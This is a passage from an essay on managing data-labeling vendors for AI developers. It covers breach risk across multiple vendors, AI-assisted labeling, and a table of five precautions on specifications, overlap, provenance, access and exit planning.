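Mercor's Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to hire their own labelers to keep data secure. His company sells recruitment tools for this, but the reason is sound. But in-house work goes badly when the people doing it were hired for something else. In June 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described a revolt in a 6,500-person unit where Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Meta's technology chief called the reorganisation "atrocious". By then Meta had bought into one vendor, paused work with another and left a third, so it had experienced most of the problems listed in the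 table within a year.

Having several vendors helped Scale's customers. OpenAI, for example, could leave easily because Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. But more vendors also mean more places for a leak. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. A buyer with 20 vendors then has a 64% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each vendor holds a twentieth of the data, the average amount leaked is the same as with one vendor, because each breach is smaller. But if each also holds the full specification, the specification is about 13 times as likely to leak. Real breaches aren't independent, because vendors use the same software, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

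Labeling data with AI makes a developer less dependent on a vendor's workforce and is especially attractive when the text or images are disturbing. OpenAI's refusal experiment, which used written rules, shows how quickly a developer can change the labels. The developer still needs people to check them, and if it uses another company's model, it depends on that company not to change or withdraw the model.

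For safety data, a mixture of in-house staff, vendors and AI seems best, because the buyer keeps the knowledge that is hardest to replace. A small in-house team writes the rules, settles doubtful cases and keeps the final tests. Two vendors supply most of the human judgements, and AI handles routine items and the first pass over disturbing ones. This costs more than giving everything to the cheapest vendor, and no study has compared the arrangements directly.

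### A minimum arrangement

Even a buyer with one main vendor and a small budget can take five precautions. They follow from the cases, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Precaution | What the buyer does | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Own the specification and gold items | Keeps the master copies and approves every vendor note and ruling | Ask the vendor for its training notes and look for rules the master copy lacks |
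| Overlap the work | Has a second vendor label some of the same items | Sort the disagreements by subject |
| Keep origin records | Stores each label with an annotator code, date and specification version | Pick ten labels and trace how each came about |
| Limit access | Gives each vendor only the items and rules it needs, and keeps final tests in-house | Count who can open the full specification |
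| Plan the exit | Receives copies of all records every week and agrees on a paid handover | Have the second vendor work from the records alone |

In the medicine project, having both vendors rate the same 1,000 replies would add only 5% to the number of ratings. About 30 of those replies would concern carers, and the vendors would disagree on all of them. If they also disagreed on 10% of the other replies, the buyer would see about 127 disagreements, and sorting them by subject would make the replies about carers stand out. This helps only if the vendors work at the same time, because the buyer can't ask the first vendor about its ratings after it has closed.

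Some of the precautions conflict. A buyer that limits access should still tell annotators what the labels are for, even if it withholds the name of the model. Detailed origin records would be valuable to a thief. Replacing names with codes reduces that risk, but the key to the codes must then remain available if the vendor closes. An outside lawyer or escrow company can hold the key, with instructions to release it to the buyer in that case.

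The exit clause needs to state that labels, notes and rulings belong to the buyer, because a liquidator sells a failed company's assets to pay its creditors. It should also allow time for a handover, such as sixty days of paid work, which would let annotators explain their unwritten rules and give them far more warning than the six days Sama's staff received. A vendor will charge for this commitment, and an insolvent one may be unable to keep it, so the weekly copies are more important.

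A yearly rehearsal would test most of the arrangement. The buyer gives the second vendor 200 difficult items and the written records, forbids it to contact the first vendor, and compares the two vendors' labels. Where the first vendor's annotators agree on one label and the second's consistently choose another, the first vendor is probably following a rule that is missing from the records. The buyer can then ask what the rule is while the first vendor is still available.
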